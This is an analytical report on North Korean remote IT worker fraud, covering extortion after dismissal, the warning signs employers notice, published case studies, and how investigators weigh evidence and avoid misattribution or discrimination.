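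Collier cautiously favours **pressure from enforcement** as the explanation for the rise in extortion. The rise coincided with more US indictments and disruptions, which may have pushed workers to find other ways of keeping up their income. Previously, a dismissed worker might give references for their other personas and try to get rehired by the same company. A worker who suspects that the employer has discovered their real identity cannot expect this to work, so they have less to lose by making a threat.

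*Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the workers' turn to Europe to the second half of 2024. That turn suggests that enforcement changed their behaviour. The evidence that enforcement caused extortion is weaker. The Record presented the FBI's January 2025 notice as confirming that extortion had risen with law enforcement scrutiny, but the FBI had reported only the extortion. The first two demands in the indictment came before May 2022, when US agencies issued their advisory about the scheme. Enforcement could explain why demands became more frequent or more ambitious, but workers were already making them without it.

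Opportunism at dismissal fits the early cases better than planned extortion does. The workers demanded sums close to a final pay cheque. The Texas worker, who had been earning about $4,500 a month, asked for roughly half of that, and the Oregon worker's $10,000 was less than a month's pay. Someone who had planned the extortion from the start would probably have asked for more, particularly when releasing the material could cause hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

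The larger demands of 2024 look less like attempts to collect a final payment. Taking data within days of starting a job also suggests some planning, though perhaps not much. Developers copy code for many reasons, and a team that routinely keeps everything will have material it can threaten to release whenever a job ends badly.

The hardest explanation to test is that superiors directed the extortion. The FBI says the workers steal data and extort victims under the direction of the North Korean government, but this describes the programme as a whole and doesn't establish who decided on any particular demand. In the indictment, prosecutors allege that senior managers directed where the salary and extortion payments went, but not that they ordered the three demands. The managers tracked interviews, jobs obtained, revenue, new accounts and Americans recruited. Ransoms are not listed separately,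 though they would presumably have counted as revenue.

All three people accused of making the extortion demands were "Group Leaders", middle managers who supervised other workers and sometimes took jobs themselves. Ordinary workers held the four placements in which prosecutors describe no extortion. Seven placements selected by prosecutors are too few to establish a pattern, but they are evidence against the idea that desperate recruits made the demands without their supervisors' knowledge.

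The demands also involved colleagues' accounts. The Oregon demand named an account opened by another Group Leader, who later threatened the Texas firm. Three days after the Indiana nonprofit paid, the worker moved funds from the receiving account to one that a colleague controlled. At the very least, then, the workers used the team's shared payment system for the demands.

A superior can also encourage extortion without ordering it. The Silverstar companies held "socialism competitions" with bonuses for the highest earners, and a worker who has just lost a job still has to meet the month's target. Under these pressures, many workers could make similar demands without anyone in Pyongyang approving each one.

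CrowdStrike's account of workers handing over access is better evidence that they are being directed, because a second team with different skills is involved. But the account is about intelligence collection, and a team that wants to stay inside a valuable target would have reason to forbid a ransom demand, which would alert the victim.

The evidence suggests that by 2021 supervisors at some front companies were already using stolen data to extort a last payment, and that the practice probably grew when enforcement made dismissed workers less likely to be rehired. It is unclear whether the larger demands since 2024 reflect new instructions or just a better idea of what the data is worth.

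### Threats of violence

The FBI reported in October 2026 that workers have threatened facilitators to keep them helping and have also used threats of physical violence to demand payments. It listed these demands separately from extorting victims and did not specify whether they were made to employers, facilitators or both.

Facilitators are probably easier to threaten. The team may know where they live because the laptops are sent there, and someone who has broken the law by hosting the laptops may hesitate to call the police. The FBI nevertheless advises anyone who receives a threat to life or fears for their safety to call 911.

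## What the employer sees first

Most employers of a North Korean IT worker probably see a contractor who keeps missing meetings, or a request to send the laptop to a different address, and never receive a ransom demand. They have to decide what the behaviour means, and an ordinary explanation is usually right, because remote staff who move house or neglect their work far outnumber North Korean IT workers.

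The FBI acknowledges "significant signature overlaps" between these workers and legitimate remote employees, so it advises employers to look for several signs in combination. But an employer usually notices the signs one at a time, and each goes to whoever normally handles that kind of problem. The last column of the table is based on how large companies usually divide this work. At a start-up, one person may hear about all the signs.

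| First sign | Innocent explanation | Ordinary misconduct | North Korean worker | Who usually hears first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed meetings, camera always off | Illness, childcare, a bad connection | A meeting for another job at the same time | The team's English speaker is busy with another client | Line manager |
| Uneven work | Unfamiliar code, vague instructions | Too many jobs, or secret outsourcing | Several people share the job | Line manager, then HR |
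| Changed delivery address | A house move, a stay with family | Living somewhere the contract doesn't allow | The laptop is going to a facilitator | HR or IT support |
| Remote-control software | IT support installed it, or the employee prefers another machine | Working from an undisclosed country | Someone abroad is operating a laptop in a laptop farm | IT |
| Several logins, from different places or at once | Travel, or a VPN (a service that hides the user's location) | A password shared with a subcontractor | Team members share the account | Security |
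| Malware alert | A false alarm, an infected download | Pirated software, or snooping | The worker is installing tools for access or theft | Security |
| Copied repositories | A backup, or a habit of keeping old work | Taking code to the next employer | The team is collecting material to pass on or use in a threat | Security, if anyone logs it |
| Ransom email | A stranger's bluff | A former employee who feels cheated, or a criminal gang | The worker or a manager wants money after losing the job | Executives or legal |

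Line managers deal with missed meetings and uneven work. They have no particular reason to think about sanctions or foreign governments, so they will ask whether the person is ill, overloaded or lazy. Malware alerts go to security staff, whose job is to look for attackers.

Technical signs can be confusing too. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* describes a firm whose monitoring software had recorded China as a new employee's normal login location. It raised a serious alert on 21 August, when the employee seemed to log in from St Louis, Missouri. Software that compares users with their own past behaviour will flag a change, but may accept a suspicious location if the worker uses it from the start. Sophos (2026) describes a case at a 1,000-person US marketing firm where outside analysts instead noticed that one user kept connecting through a VPN that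 other users did not use.

Sophos reports that employers have found more peculiar signs, including several remote-management tools on one machine and Zoom calls of more than eight hours that workers used to share their screens. Employers have also found "mouse jigglers", programs that move the cursor so that a computer never looks idle. An eight-hour call is hard to explain, but the obvious explanation for a mouse jiggler is that an ordinary employee is pretending to work.

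### The employee with a second job

Overemployment means holding several full-time remote jobs at once without telling the employers. It would explain the mouse jiggler, the missed meetings, the slow replies and the camera that never comes on. A manager who suspects it can also act on it, since many contracts forbid a second job.

But North Korean workers are often overemployed too. In the cell that Nisos investigated, each worker ran up to four personas. Allens' *Detecting, mitigating and managing the modern insider threat* (2026), a law firm's podcast interview with the head of Nisos, reports that at least 20 members of the cell worked at five US companies at the same time, and none of the companies knew. The cell earned more than $4.5 million in ten months. For 20 people, that is about $22,500 each per month, more than most developers could earn from one job.

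Proof of a second job therefore doesn't rule out a North Korean worker, and neither does finding no second job, because the worker may hold one under another name. An employer could investigate carefully, confirm the moonlighting and dismiss the developer without discovering that they were a North Korean IT worker.

Overemployment does not explain a false identity, because an ordinary moonlighter is normally the person on the passport and can collect a laptop from the office if the employer insists. But a manager who has seen only late code and missed meetings has little reason to check whether the worker is who they claim to be.

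Secret outsourcing causes similar confusion. An employer who traces the work to a freelancer hired by a North Korean team might correctly conclude that the freelancer isn't North Korean and stop investigating. One reason to keep asking who organised the work is that the FBI, in several years of investigations, has found no country except North Korea that uses state resources to place whole teams in Western companies through complex employment fraud. That finding is a good reason to consider North Korea when several linked identities turn up, but it doesn't help much with one unreliable contractor.

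### Dismissed for poor performance

Secureworks published the best-known case of this kind of mistake in mid-October 2024, and The Record quotes the main passages of the Secureworks report. The BBC's *Firm hacked after accidentally hiring North Korean cyber criminal* reports that the victim, which was in the UK, the US or Australia, did not want to be named but let Secureworks describe the incident to warn others. Outsiders therefore can't check the details with the victim.

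*Company hacked after accidentally hiring North Korean cyber criminal* (Carroll, 2024) describes a company that hired a technician on a fixed-term contract in mid-2024. He had faked his work history and personal details. At this point the company had a name, a résumé and an end date, and could classify him only as a new contractor.

Within days, he was copying data. CyberScoop reports that he used the virtual desktop the company had given him. The Record mentions no alert at this stage, so the company probably still saw him as just a new contractor. Anyone who noticed the downloads could reasonably have labeled them a "breach of data policy", and the contractor could have said that he was making a backup.

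The company then paid him for four months despite concerns about his work, according to Irish Legal News' *And finally… catfished*. By then he could have been taken for a poor performer or for someone holding several jobs at once. Nobody has published details of the poor performance, so it is impossible to tell whether his work looked like that of one weak developer or several people taking turns.

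The company ended the contract for poor performance. The performance was poor, but the company may have been wrong to treat that as the whole explanation.

Soon afterwards, the company received emails from an outside Outlook address. One had ZIP files of proof of the theft attached, and another demanded a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency. More proof then came from a Gmail address. The company now knew it had lost data, and "extortion, probably by a former contractor" fitted the facts. Nothing in the emails, as Secureworks described them, suggested that a government was involved, and a criminal who had broken into the contractor's account could have sent the same ones. The size of the demand was a clue, though, because somebody arguing about a last pay cheque would normally ask for much less.

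Secureworks, which investigated the case, attributed it to a North Korean group it calls Nickel Tapestry, Infosecurity Magazine reported. This is a private company's judgement, made with access to evidence that outsiders haven't seen. It deserves more weight than a suspicion but isn't an official confirmation. Secureworks has not said whether the victim paid.

If the job began in mid-2024 and lasted four months, the contractor's dismissal, his emails and the attribution to North Korea all came within a few weeks, before Secureworks published in October. The company apparently had no idea while he was working there, and might never have found out without his threat, which led it to look again.

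### A malware alert comes first

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff in computer security, wanted a software engineer for its internal AI team. Its chief executive, Sjouwerman (2024), writes in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* that the company interviewed the applicant, ran background checks and verified references. The applicant used a real American's stolen identity and an AI-altered stock photograph.

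KnowBe4's new employee began loading malware as soon as the company's Mac arrived, according to ITPro's *Cyber firm KnowBe4 unknowingly hired a North Korean hacker*. On 15 July 2024, security software alerted KnowBe4's analysts, who asked the employee what was happening. The employee said they were following a router guide to fix a speed problem and might have caused the trouble by accident.

The analysts then tried to get the employee on a call and judged that the activity might be intentional, according to KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary*. At that point, "possible malicious insider" was the fitting label. KnowBe4 then shared its data with the FBI and the security company Mandiant to corroborate its findings, and concluded that the employee was a North Korean IT worker. Sjouwerman published this on 23 July, eight days after the alert, and said the company had lost no data.

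KnowBe4's attribution is **confirmed by the employer**, which says it consulted Mandiant and the FBI. However, *US Cybersecurity Firm Accidentally Hires North Korean Hacker* (Rowe, 2024) reported two days later that nobody had yet confirmed the employee was working for a state. An employer can be quite sure that an employee is a fraud, and even of where the person comes from, before anyone has established who was directing them.

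KnowBe4 reacted faster than the company in the Secureworks case, mainly because the first sign went to people who could investigate it. A malware alert is also less ambiguous than four months of disappointing work. But KnowBe4 sells security training, so its analysts were presumably more watchful than most. At a smaller company, whoever received the alert might have accepted the worker's explanation about the router.

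The New Zealand business that refused to pay a North Korean contractor first became suspicious of the contractor's identity details and went to the National Cyber Security Centre and the police, according to News Wire's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026). Their investigation confirmed that the contractor was from North Korea. The company already knew this when it received the threat to release data, so it was unlikely to mistake the threat for an angry contractor's pay claim.

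### Three cases that came out in 2026

In British Columbia, the employer apparently noticed nothing. Between 2023 and 2025, a staffing firm supplied four developers who worked on the province's business registry, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026). The Canadian broadcaster CBC concluded in November 2026, after a year-long investigation, that all four were "likely" North Korean. This **suspected** attribution comes from journalists and at least one private investigator. The provincial government either did not respond to CBC's questions or declined to comment because of an election.

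The first developer called himself Kevin Zhang, and the firm's owner thought his résumé was "ideal". Sadek (2026) writes in *North Koreans infiltrated Canadian workforce in weapons financing scheme, CBC documentary finds* that CBC found two fake Chinese passports in his online repository, and that their photographs did not match the one on his portfolio website. Zhang then recommended the three other developers as former colleagues. A good contractor would also recommend good former colleagues, so the referrals probably counted in all four developers' favour.

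The worker's nationality is better established in the US federal agency case, where an FBI official confirmed it. Todd Hemmen told a conference on 28 July 2026 that the previous week the bureau had found a North Korean remote IT worker working for the federal government, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. He said the FBI was still establishing the facts, and the bureau did not name the agency or describe the job.

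It isn't clear whether the government employed the worker directly. Alger (2026) writes in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that a federal agency hired the worker, but the outlet that broke the story thought a remote contractor more likely, because the government checks its direct hires extensively. The public also doesn't know what anyone noticed first. Megan Mocho, a lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *FBI Investigating North Korean Remote IT Staffer Working for U.S. Agency* (2026), said her biggest question was "what, if any, red flags were available". Until that is known, the case can't be used as an example of an employer overlooking warning signs.

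South Korean police disclosed their first such case in October 2026. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that they had found a suspected North Korean doing development work at a private company the year before. The attribution is still unconfirmed, and the police are tracing the payments and looking for links to an organised group. They say they detected the worker independently. The published account doesn't include the employer's view, so the company may have thought it had a satisfactory developer until the police contacted it.

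### Why employers misread the signs

The best-documented cause is that the evidence is divided. In British Columbia, the staffing firm had emails in which Zhang and the other developers repeatedly changed their bank details. The province made the final hiring decisions after an interview that, according to the firm's owner, would have lasted 30 minutes and covered technical skills. The fake passports were in an online repository. Michael Barnhart, a former US Army intelligence officer who now investigates North Korea privately, told CBC that cryptocurrency companies and other firms had also been tracking Zhang, and that each had different information.

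An official who knew that four developers had come through one recommendation and that they all kept changing banks would have had good reason to ask questions, though nobody can show that the province would have caught Zhang if it had seen the emails. When CBC later made a freedom of information request, the ministry where Zhang had worked said it couldn't find an employee by that name. This may simply be because he was a contractor, but it suggests how hard it would be for a client to reconstruct what happened.

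The same division exists within companies, and the FBI and Welling et al. both advise departments to work together. Their advice is informed, but it doesn't establish how many cases companies have missed because departments didn't share information.

An employer can dismiss a worker and end its inquiry before anyone asks who the worker was, though the evidence for this is a handful of cases. In one Secureworks investigation, a contractor gave a reference for a second contractor, whom the company later dismissed. The company then hired a third contractor, whom Secureworks also considered likely to be fraudulent, according to The Record. The replacement was probably part of the same network.

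The reason employers stop looking is mostly inferred. An HR department needs only one adequate ground to end a contract, and poor performance is usually enough. Once the person has gone, further investigation costs money and doesn't seem to solve any remaining problem. Nobody knows how often this happens, and the published cases can't be used to estimate it because they are the ones in which somebody looked again.

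When the work is competent, an employer lacks the most obvious reason to investigate. An article in Fortune (2025) describes workers who arrived on time, beat their deadlines, never turned on their cameras and then disappeared without notice. A manager would probably record such a worker as a good employee who left badly. In a better-documented case, Chonsurim developers freelanced for a US software maker for eight years, and their work satisfied the client. There are also several examples of poor work, and no published figures show which is more common. Employers are more likely to notice the bad developers, so the known cases may make the workers look less capable than they are.

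Axios' *North Korean scammers land jobs in U.S. with help from Chinese companies* (2025) reports that nearly every Fortune 500 company has struggled with North Korean applicants, but few companies talk about the problem publicly because they are embarrassed and fear retaliation from law enforcement. The victim in the Secureworks case and the owner of the Canadian staffing firm insisted on anonymity. KnowBe4's chief executive did speak openly, and acknowledged that the incident was embarrassing for the company.

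The companies in these examples already knew or suspected what had happened. Embarrassment may also affect the original diagnosis, for instance by making a company reluctant to pay for an investigation whose result it would rather not announce, but that is only an inference. Companies' silence probably leads other employers to misread their own cases, because they have fewer examples to learn from. Mocho asked for "transparency with specificity" about the workers' tactics for much the same reason.

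The legal reasons for caution are clearer than the evidence that employers act on them. Welling and colleagues remind employers that they must follow antidiscrimination, immigration, employment and privacy rules when they investigate suspected fraudulent workers. A manager who singles out a developer for having an East Asian face or an odd accent may be breaking the law and will often be wrong, so poor performance is a much easier reason to give in a dismissal letter.

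According to *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (Fisch, Junck and colleagues, 2026), a company that unknowingly hired one of these workers may face criminal liability, so some employers may also prefer not to put a suspicion in writing. No published case shows an employer choosing the milder label for this reason. The same liability could instead lead a company to record its suspicion, since it can no longer claim ignorance if it keeps paying the worker after becoming suspicious.

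## How investigators tell a North Korean case from other fraud

An employer investigating a suspicious worker has to find out whether the person is using a false identity and, if so, whether North Korea is behind it. A laptop and a few documents are often enough to establish the false identity. Showing that North Korea directs the worker is much harder, because most traces a North Korean IT worker leaves could also come from a private fraudster or an employee who has secretly moved abroad.

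Three investigations by Huntress, a security company that monitors its clients' computers, illustrate how North Korean cases differ from other fraud. *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes five people whom Huntress identified in 2026 as "likely" North Korean workers. They worked not only in IT but also in medicine and in sales and marketing.

### Logins and working hours

In February 2026 an Australian client told Huntress it suspected three healthcare employees of being North Koreans posing as Chinese. Huntress reviewed six months of the client's Microsoft 365 logs and found all three accounts signing in through Astrill, a commercial VPN that earlier reports had linked to North Korean IT workers. The accounts also used a paid proxy service and a hosting company that Dutch investigators appear to have raided.

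Login records like these can show that people are hiding their location, and that supposedly separate people are hiding it in the same way, but the records rarely show where anyone is. Someone who lives in China has an innocent reason to use a VPN, since the government blocks many foreign websites. Huntress warns that VPN use alone often produces false alarms.

Huntress then checked when the three were active. Activity peaked at exactly midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in Pyongyang but also, as Huntress acknowledges, 8 a.m. in China and mid-to-late morning in Sydney. The employees claimed to be Chinese and worked for an Australian company, so the peak hardly helps to distinguish Pyongyang from Shanghai. It is odder that less than 50% of each person's activity fell within expected business hours. Several people may have been sharing each account, but a second job or a habit of working at night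 could produce the same pattern.

North Korean workers don't necessarily work Pyongyang hours, since most of those abroad are in China. The Chollima Group, which researches the workers, studied data that password-stealing malware had copied from five computers. It has high confidence that North Korean IT workers used them. Four of the computers appeared to be in Khabarovsk, Russia, where 9 a.m. is 11 p.m. UTC, and the fifth appeared to be in Hong Kong.

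Small typing delays can also suggest that someone is controlling a laptop remotely, because keystrokes take longer to arrive from a distant keyboard. A barely noticeable delay first exposed one impostor at Amazon, according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025). A slow home connection can also cause a delay, so a delay is a reason to examine the laptop but doesn't prove that its user is an impostor.

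### Devices attached to the laptop

In August 2026 a financial services firm asked Huntress about a new employee after another security company had warned it about that person. Huntress had no software on the employee's laptop yet, but Windows had kept a history of the networks and devices the laptop had connected to.

The firm's IT provider set up the laptop on 24 July, and it seems to have reached its destination by the 27th. Early on 31 July someone connected it to a travel router for many hours, possibly while moving it again. At 16:51 UTC it joined a home wireless network called "Pickle_Rick". Just over four hours later, someone attached a PiKVM, a KVM-over-IP device. Within fifteen minutes the laptop had switched to a wired connection, and it never used wireless again, as expected of a machine kept in one place in a laptop farm.

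On 3 August the user downloaded a profile picture minutes after an unknown person uploaded it to a file-sharing site. The picture was an altered photograph from a real person's GitHub profile. The next day someone attached a Guermok capture card, which can feed outside video into Zoom as though it came from a webcam.

The devices are good evidence that someone had prepared the laptop for use from elsewhere. IT administrators and hobbyists have innocent uses for a PiKVM, but they don't usually connect one to a new work laptop a few hours after it is delivered. An American working several remote jobs might also use one, and Huntress says that the capture card alone is not evidence of North Korean involvement. Huntress told the firm that the employee's identity was "questionable". The firm said this confirmed its suspicions, because the employee had been reluctant to appear on camera and had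 refused to show the room they were in. This behavior is further evidence of deception, but it does not indicate the employee's nationality.

Huntress next searched other clients' machines for the same two devices and found one more suspected worker, a sales and marketing employee hired 13 days earlier. Huntress doesn't say how many people with both devices it cleared, so outsiders can't tell how often the combination is innocent.

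### Identity documents

Two of the healthcare employees each had photographs of a Chinese passport, an identity card and an electricity bill in their OneDrive accounts. The two sets had too much in common, though each looked valid at first glance. Both passports came from Shenzhen, with issue dates one day apart. The identity cards had the same validity dates and came from the same police station, and the two employees supposedly lived on the same street. Someone had photographed both sets from the same angle with an iPhone 15 Pro Max, taking the passport pictures eight minutes apart. The backs of the two identity cards had the same damage, so Huntress thinks someone photographed one card twice by mistake. The Chinese electricity bills contained garbled English and links to a power company in Arizona.

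The match is strong evidence that one person prepared both identities, because two friends might live on one street, apply for passports together and borrow the same phone, but they wouldn't share an identity card. However, any competent document broker could have prepared both for any customer. The phone's clock was set to UTC+3, the time in Moscow, Istanbul and Nairobi, which is at most a clue to where the photographer was.

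The sales employee's documents, by contrast, had valid identification numbers, probably because the numbers belonged to a real person, but someone had replaced the photograph. Huntress found a mugshot, published by police, of a person with the same full name, date of birth and licence location but a different face. This was lucky, since most victims of identity theft have no mugshot online.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, distinguishes between forgeries, genuine documents that the workers have stolen or borrowed, and identities that mix real and invented details. Close inspection may expose a forgery, but when a document is borrowed, investigators have to compare the person on it with the person doing the work.

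### Contact details, payments and known personas

A single applicant's contact details are usually weak evidence. Nisos (2026) reports that the suspected worker who applied to be its AI architect had a newly created email address, but many people open one for a job search. Contact details are more useful when they recur under different names. ITPro reports that Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, advises employers to search their own databases for repeated patterns in résumés, emails, phone numbers and education. Fisch and colleagues also suggest looking for copied portfolio text. Repetition can still be innocent, for example when a staffing agency puts its own phone number on every résumé, or when several applicants ask a chatbot to describe the same kind of job.

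Payment records can also raise suspicion, for example when two employees who aren't a couple share a bank account. An employer can see only the first account that receives the salary, while banks and police can follow the money further. If the money reaches a sanctioned North Korean company, as it did in the payments that DTEX traced to Korea Ryonbong, that is direct evidence of who benefits, but very few employers will ever have such evidence.

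Investigators can also look for links to personas already attributed to North Korea. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* draws on video evidence of workers renting other people's accounts and using tools to run many accounts at once. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that one cluster of workers, suspected of maintaining 22 invented personas, applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. An employer that finds one of these personas among its applicants can use what investigators know about the other 21.

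The value of such a link depends on how specific it is. If two personas share a password or a private email account, the same people probably control both. In the August case, Huntress noted only that the user's Gmail address followed a "similar naming convention" to addresses that North Korean workers had used before, which is weak evidence at best. If investigators wrongly attribute one persona to North Korea, they may also misattribute everyone linked to it, including strangers who used the same identity broker.

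### Why one sign is not enough

In its October 2026 notice, the FBI said no single indicator can identify these workers reliably. The teams work in such varied ways that any one sign will be missing from many cases, and the signs are also common in legitimate remote work. The FBI's "identity in depth" approach adds up weak and moderate signals and treats the total as grounds for scrutiny, not as proof.

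Some employers prefer a quicker test. Harrison Leggio told Fortune (2025) that he asks candidates to say something negative about Kim Jong Un, and that they usually panic and block him. He called this seemingly "foolproof". But he can't learn much about the people who block him, and some may just find the request strange. And if a North Korean team has hired a freelancer in Nigeria to do the interview, the freelancer can easily insult Kim.

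The following example uses likelihood ratios to show how much an employer can learn from a single sign. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. The calculation also needs a prior, which is the probability before anyone considers the evidence. **All the numbers are illustrative, not measurements.** Suppose that 1% of 100,000 remote workers are North Korean, and that an investigator looks for three signs in turn.

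| Sign | How common it is | Likelihood ratio | North Koreans left | Others left | Probability of being North Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Works mostly outside business hours | 60% of North Koreans, 20% of others | 3 | 600 | 19,800 | 3% |
| KVM-over-IP device | 40% of North Koreans, 2% of others | 20 | 240 | 396 | 38% |
| Laptop sent to an address not on the worker's ID | 40% of North Koreans, 10% of others | 4 | 96 | about 40 | 71% |

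Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds that the worker is North Korean start at 1 to 99, and the three ratios multiply to 240, so the odds become 240 to 99, a probability of 71%. The KVM device alone would raise the probability only from 1% to about 17%. Although the device is twenty times as common among North Korean workers, about five out of six people who have it would not be North Korean, because other workers outnumber North Korean ones 99 to 1.

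The 71% is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent of one another once we know whether the worker is North Korean. An American who has secretly moved to Thailand and left the company laptop with a friend may well have a KVM device, odd working hours and an unexpected delivery address, all for the same reason. Once the investigator has found the device, the other two signs are unsurprising under either explanation and should hardly change the estimate. If they add nothing, the probability stays at 17%, so the right answer lies between 17% and 71%, depending on how much the signs overlap. A résumé that matches a known persona would raise the estimate more than another sign that someone is using the laptop from abroad.

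The starting probability matters just as much. If only one worker in 1,000 were North Korean, the same three signs would imply a 19% probability even without any overlap. In the Huntress cases, most clients were already suspicious before they called, so the starting probability was presumably well above that of a random employee. The ratios also depend on whom the "others" include. KVM devices may be rare among honest staff but fairly common among people secretly holding several jobs. Neither Huntress nor the FBI gives figures for honest employees, which an investigator would need to replace the invented ratios with real ones.

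### Missing a state worker or accusing the wrong person

Suppose a North Korean team wins a job under an American name and passes all the work to a developer in Lahore. Investigators may find a Pakistani internet address, Pakistani working hours and eventually the developer, who admits to writing the code. This evidence is genuine, but it leads them to conclude wrongly that North Korea wasn't involved. To discover North Korea's role, they would have to ask who recruited the developer, who keeps the rest of the salary and who controls the persona's email, and the developer may not know.

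The opposite mistake can harm a legitimate foreign worker, or anyone who looks or sounds like one. An interviewer named Kim told the Korea JoongAng Daily that he became suspicious when three candidates with names like Steven Smith turned out to be Asian men with non-native accents. He withheld judgement because he worried about racial profiling. He was right to be careful, because many Asian Americans have such names and some of them grew up speaking another language. Many honest immigrants also have browser tools for English translation and pronunciation, as the sales employee in the Huntress case did.

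Welling and colleagues advise employers to rely on objective signs, such as mismatched documents or unauthorised remote-access tools, and to apply the same checks to everyone in similar roles. The FBI says that requiring a US passport or several forms of identification can make things harder for North Korean workers, but such checks can cause legal trouble. When employers complete Form I-9, the US form for verifying the right to work, demanding extra documents or one particular document may be discriminatory, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Employers who want stronger identity checks therefore need to keep them separate from that form and avoid applying them only to people who seem foreign. Requiring a US passport would also exclude lawful workers who aren't US citizens.

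Identity theft victims can be harmed a second time when employers blacklist their names. Nametag's *Why Does the North Korean IT Worker Scheme Keep Working?* suggests that a LinkedIn profile and a common name are enough to make a developer a suitable target. Aggressive controls carry a high risk of such false positives, so the FBI advises employers to review flagged cases properly and adjust their controls based on the results.

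Investigators can also mistake an unrelated fraudster for a North Korean worker. The fraudster has still deceived the employer, but the mistake may lead the employer to withhold wages under sanctions law or make an accusation that results in a defamation claim, and nobody may look for the real culprits. This confusion could become more common, since anyone can buy an Astrill subscription and a PiKVM. CyberScoop's *What to do if your company discovers a North Korean worker* quotes the lawyer Matthew Welling, who told a conference panel in September 2025 that "more groups are picking up the playbook".

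Research suggests that hacking groups are also becoming easier to imitate. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to behave like five state-backed hacking groups, including North Korea's Lazarus Group. In ten experiments on a simulated company network, 55 to 80% of the techniques the agents used matched the documented profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers concluded that techniques alone are no longer a sound basis for attribution. They studied network intrusions, not hiring fraud, and didn't test whether experienced analysts would be fooled. Still, the IT workers' methods are at least as easy to copy, because governments and security companies have published them in detail.

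### Security companies' interest in the label

Security companies have found much of the public evidence about these workers, and they also sell protection against them. That protection is easier to sell against North Korean spies than against employees who secretly hold second jobs. Nametag, which sells identity checks, advertises a "North Korean IT Worker Defense Checklist" by asserting that the checks in the governments' July 2026 alert don't work.

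Endorsed, a start-up that screens job applications, estimates that 47% of applications for remote IT jobs in the US now carry patterns associated with North Korean schemes, though this does not mean that North Koreans sent 47% of the applications (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). Among the flagged applications, 26.5% claimed to come from Texas, and common first names included Sai, Michael and David. Without the same figures for unflagged applications, investigators cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for these traits. Sai is a common Indian name, so an employer who used the list as a filter would turn away many genuine applicants of Indian origin. Endorsed's chief executive, David Head, says that one or even several of these traits should never make an applicant suspicious on their own.

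CrowdStrike makes a much stronger claim about its accuracy. After it notified more than 150 customers of North Korean insiders, Adam Meyers said that "every single one was a true positive", according to the AI Incident Database. He based this on conversations with the victims, who can confirm that a developer's identity was false but usually have no independent way of knowing that the developer was North Korean. CrowdStrike had also shared its information with the FBI, which makes the claim more credible, but a perfect record across more than 150 companies would be remarkable for any method.

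Nisos attributes the cell it infiltrated to North Korea with high confidence, citing the cell's use of Astrill, PiKVM devices and cryptocurrency payments, and its focus on earning money from real jobs. An ordinary group of fraudsters could use the same tools and would also want salaries, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. The members' mentions of Mount Tarak in their private chats are more specific evidence. Agreement between several security companies also adds less support if they all rely on the same published list of signs.

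The companies may still be right. They see far more cases than any single employer, and they would soon lose business if they kept accusing their clients' honest staff. The best of them publish enough detail for others to challenge their conclusions, as Huntress did with the midnight peak.

### What to keep before dismissing anyone

Once dismissed, the worker has little reason to answer questions, and the employer's routine procedures begin to destroy the evidence. The last column of the table is based on ordinary office practice.

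| What to keep | What it may show | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop, without wiping or resetting it | Attached devices, earlier networks, browsing history | IT prepares it for the next employee |
| Login and VPN records | Hidden locations, hours, links between accounts | The system deletes old records automatically |
| Original image files of identity documents | The camera, its time zone, signs of editing | HR keeps only a printout or screenshot |
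| Interview images and recordings | Whether the person interviewed did the job | The recruiter deletes them after hiring |
| Résumé, references, emails and phone numbers | Links to other personas | HR clears out old applications |
| Every version of the bank details | Accounts in common with other workers | Payroll overwrites the old details |
| Delivery records and messages | Facilitators, changes in who was writing | The employer closes the worker's accounts |

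The laptop matters most because some evidence exists only there. In the August case, Huntress reconstructed events from a week before it installed its own software, which it couldn't have done if somebody had reset the machine. DTEX recommends treating a remote employee's report of a lost or stolen laptop as a possible security incident, and preserving logs and devices when a worker suddenly disengages.

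Fortune advises employers to suspend all access at once, while the lawyers and investigators on CyberScoop's panel recommend staying in contact with the worker. An employer can do both by blaming the lost access on a technical problem. Welling said the workers are usually "very cooperative", because they hope for another pay cheque or a severance payment, and that some will arrange for someone to return the laptop for money. But any payment may break sanctions law, so the employer should get legal advice first. Welling and colleagues suggest it may be possible to block the money or hold it in escrow.

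Even a complete set of evidence may not identify the worker. A laptop kept in a facilitator's spare room, for example, may show only that someone connected to it from elsewhere.

### How to state confidence

Evan Wolff, another lawyer on the panel, said that nobody tells a company early on that "this person is definitely North Korean". A useful report therefore gives a separate judgement on each claim. In the healthcare case, investigators might write that one person almost certainly prepared both sets of documents, that the employees were probably North Korean workers, and that there is no evidence of which state body directed them.

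An investigator's report should also distinguish between how likely something is and how good the evidence for it is. The 71% in the worked example is less precise than it looks because it depends on invented ratios. An investigator who reached that figure from rough guesses should write "more likely than not, with low confidence". High confidence requires several independent kinds of evidence, including at least one that would be hard to explain without North Korean involvement, such as payments to a sanctioned company or private messages between team members. "Confirmed" is best kept for cases that an authority with access to such evidence has publicly attributed to North Korea, and the report should name that authority.

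Anyone repeating a finding should preserve this caution. Huntress headed one case "DPRK worker in the financial services industry" but told the client only that the employee's identity was questionable. In its July alert, the FBI likewise says only that several warning signs together indicate "a possibility" that an applicant is a North Korean IT worker.

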